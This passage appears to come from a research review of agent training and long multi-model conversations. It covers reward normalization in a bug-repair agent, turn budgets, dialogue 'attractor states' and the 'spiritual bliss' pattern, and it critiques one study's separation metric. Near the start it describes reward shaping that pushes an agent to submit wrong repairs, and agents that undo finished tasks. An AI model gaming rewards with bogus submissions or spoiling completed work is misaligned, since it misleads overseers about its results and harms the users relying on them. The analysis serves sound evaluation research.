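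In a second experiment, an agent repaired bugs in real software projects. A repair that failed the project's tests scored 0, while a crash, a time-out, a missing repair or one that couldn't be applied scored −0.2. Normalization can enlarge this small difference. If eight of 16 attempts produce a wrong repair and the other eight produce none, the wrong repairs get an advantage of +1 and the missing ones get −1. Success and failure are equally far apart in a group that solves the task half the time. The agent then has a strong incentive to submit something, even though no attempt in the group was correct.

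These rules still count a time-out as a failure when the agent only needed more turns. Some agents did need more. Pu and colleagues trained the AppWorld agent with at most 50 turns and 32K tokens, then tested it with 100 turns and 61K:

| Test | Training budget | Larger budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 54.6% | 66.1% |
| Software repair | 47.9% | 50.2% |

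The software agent trained with a budget of 80 turns and 36K tokens and also received a larger one in the second test. These policies could evidently use runs longer than any in their training. The ability didn't come from reinforcement learning alone, because the untrained model also improved on normal AppWorld tasks, from 22.8% to 32.4%. The turn and token budgets increased together, so the results don't show which mattered.

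### Agents that carry on after finishing

A larger budget also gives an agent more time to spoil a finished result. AppWorld's tests check the final state, so an agent that completed a task and then undid it would get the same failing score as one that never completed it. The success rate therefore can't show how often this happens.

Direct measurements are scarce. The household tasks described earlier come closest, but their figures don't separate agents that undid a finished result from agents that merely failed to stop.

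Long episodes are not good evidence of the problem either. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) ran two language models on 303 text-based games with at most 512 steps per episode. The larger model did better on 270 of the games, and its episodes were shorter, averaging 23.9 turns against 72.8 for the smaller model. The paper suggests that the stronger model went straight to its goals while the weaker one repeated unproductive actions. If so, long episodes mostly come from agents that haven't finished.

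A tester could measure the problem properly by running the task's checks after every turn and noting when they first pass, while letting the agent stop as it normally would. The tester could then distinguish agents that stop promptly, agents that do harmless extra work and agents that break what they have done.

### Debates between copies of a model

When two language models talk to each other, each can end its own message but not the conversation. A program passes every message to the other model and asks for a reply until the conversation reaches the number of turns the researchers chose.

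*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports on 20-turn debates about 20 controversial topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty. Two copies of the same model argued opposite sides in self-play, while two different models debated in mixed play. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the debates of different models ended.

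They report that each model's debates ended in a region of its own, which they call an attractor-like basin. Their separation score compares the final replies of a model A with those of the nearest other model, B:

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between a final reply of A and one of B. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08 across eight models. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the distance to the nearest other region exceeds the model's own spread.

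But the score is above 1 for any data of this kind. If D is the distance between the two centres, then

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

Dividing by W(A) gives a number greater than 1. Two identical clouds of points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The score therefore can't show that the regions are separate.

Other parts of the study are better evidence, and they make it reasonable to conclude that models have characteristic ways of debating. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places, and models still separated when they had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. The replies also differed in style. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automated judge gave Claude Haiku 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next-highest model 0.12.

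An attractor must draw in nearby trajectories and hold them after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping compared the spread of each model's replies across debate topics at the first and last turns. The spread shrank by 13% to 40% for three models and grew by 31% to 159% for the other five. This doesn't rule out an attractor, which can be a broad region, but most of these debates were not converging on a common state. They also treated the last reply as the endpoint, whether or not the debate had settled.

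The mixed debates, which pair two different models, come closest to a disturbance test. Averaged over 17 pairs, the two models' final replies were 23.6% closer together than in self-play. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. These figures measure how well a model resists its partner's continued influence. To measure recovery, a tester could let Haiku debate another model for ten turns, replace the partner with a second Haiku, and see whether the conversation returns to Haiku's usual region.

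### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping, this happened in more than 90% of the conversations. The exchanges began with philosophy, moved on to mutual gratitude, and ended in symbols and very few words.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested seven newer or smaller models. Two copies of each exchanged 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!". Both copies had the same instructions, which offered "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction". A judge model then assigned each stretch of 14 messages to one of six ordered phases. The last two, spiritual or meditative convergence and symbolic compression, counted as spiritual bliss.

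Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Of the 30 dialogues used to compare later behaviour, 21 ended in bliss. The pattern therefore appears in models from several companies, but not in every model from the company that first reported it.

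Staying in the same phase for 30 messages or more is good evidence that the pattern lasts. However, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, and it had to choose from phases the researchers had already arranged as a progression towards bliss.

The evidence that conversations with different starting points also move toward this pattern is weaker, because nearly all the conversations started the same way. In three extra dialogues, DeepSeek received the same instructions but an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!". Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe one of these as a dialogue about arithmetic, which suggests that the first message can keep a conversation away from bliss. If so, the basin of attraction covers open-ended conversations but not every conversation the model could have.

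They also interrupted the finished dialogues for another purpose, adding survey questions and harmful requests to the end of each transcript and recording the answers. The models' stated beliefs had shifted, and most models with room for improvement gave safe responses more often. Safety gains were larger after dialogues that ended in bliss, but those dialogues came mostly from different models than the rest, and an arithmetic dialogue also made DeepSeek safer. The answers show that a long conversation affects what comes next, but they don't test recovery, because each question went to a separate copy of the transcript and the dialogue didn't resume afterwards. A recovery test would insert a message on an unrelated topic, such as tax law, and let the two copies of the model continue for another 30 messages.

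Any attractor here would also have to be in topic or style, because the full transcript grows with every message and the complete state never repeats, much as a walking robot's position never does. Repeated paraphrasing is a simpler case. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased a text, then kept paraphrasing the result until it alternated between two versions. If the model receives only the latest version each time, the state can repeat exactly, and a tester can change a few words and check whether the same cycle returns.

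### Whether episodic training is responsible

The way models are trained may explain these patterns, though neither dialogue study tests this. Training stops at the end of a response or a task, so a conversation that continues long after its subject is exhausted may be unfamiliar to the model, as the goal cell is to the corridor agent.

Other explanations fit the same observations. Ko and Geiping mention one in which each copy answers its partner's positive tone with a slightly more positive one, so that a small initial bias grows over many turns. This requires both copies to share the bias, but no particular kind of training episode. Wang and colleagues attribute the paraphrasing cycles to next-token prediction itself, which models learn before any reinforcement learning. The instructions may also contribute, since an invitation to explore anything favours open-ended talk.

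The pattern may also arise partly because the models can't end the conversation. Two copies with nothing left to discuss must still produce another message, and thanks or symbols may be an easy way to do so. If this is the cause, giving the models an action that ends the dialogue should make the pattern much rarer.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared one model's survey answers and safety before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but they did not compare its long conversations. Meta's post-training of that model, Llama 3.1 70B, also used example responses and human preferences rather than the kind of reinforcement learning described here. To isolate the effect of episodes, researchers would need copies of one model trained on the same problems with different length limits, and another copy from before that training. They could then run them all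 through the same long dialogues, interrupt them in the same way, and compare how the dialogues develop.
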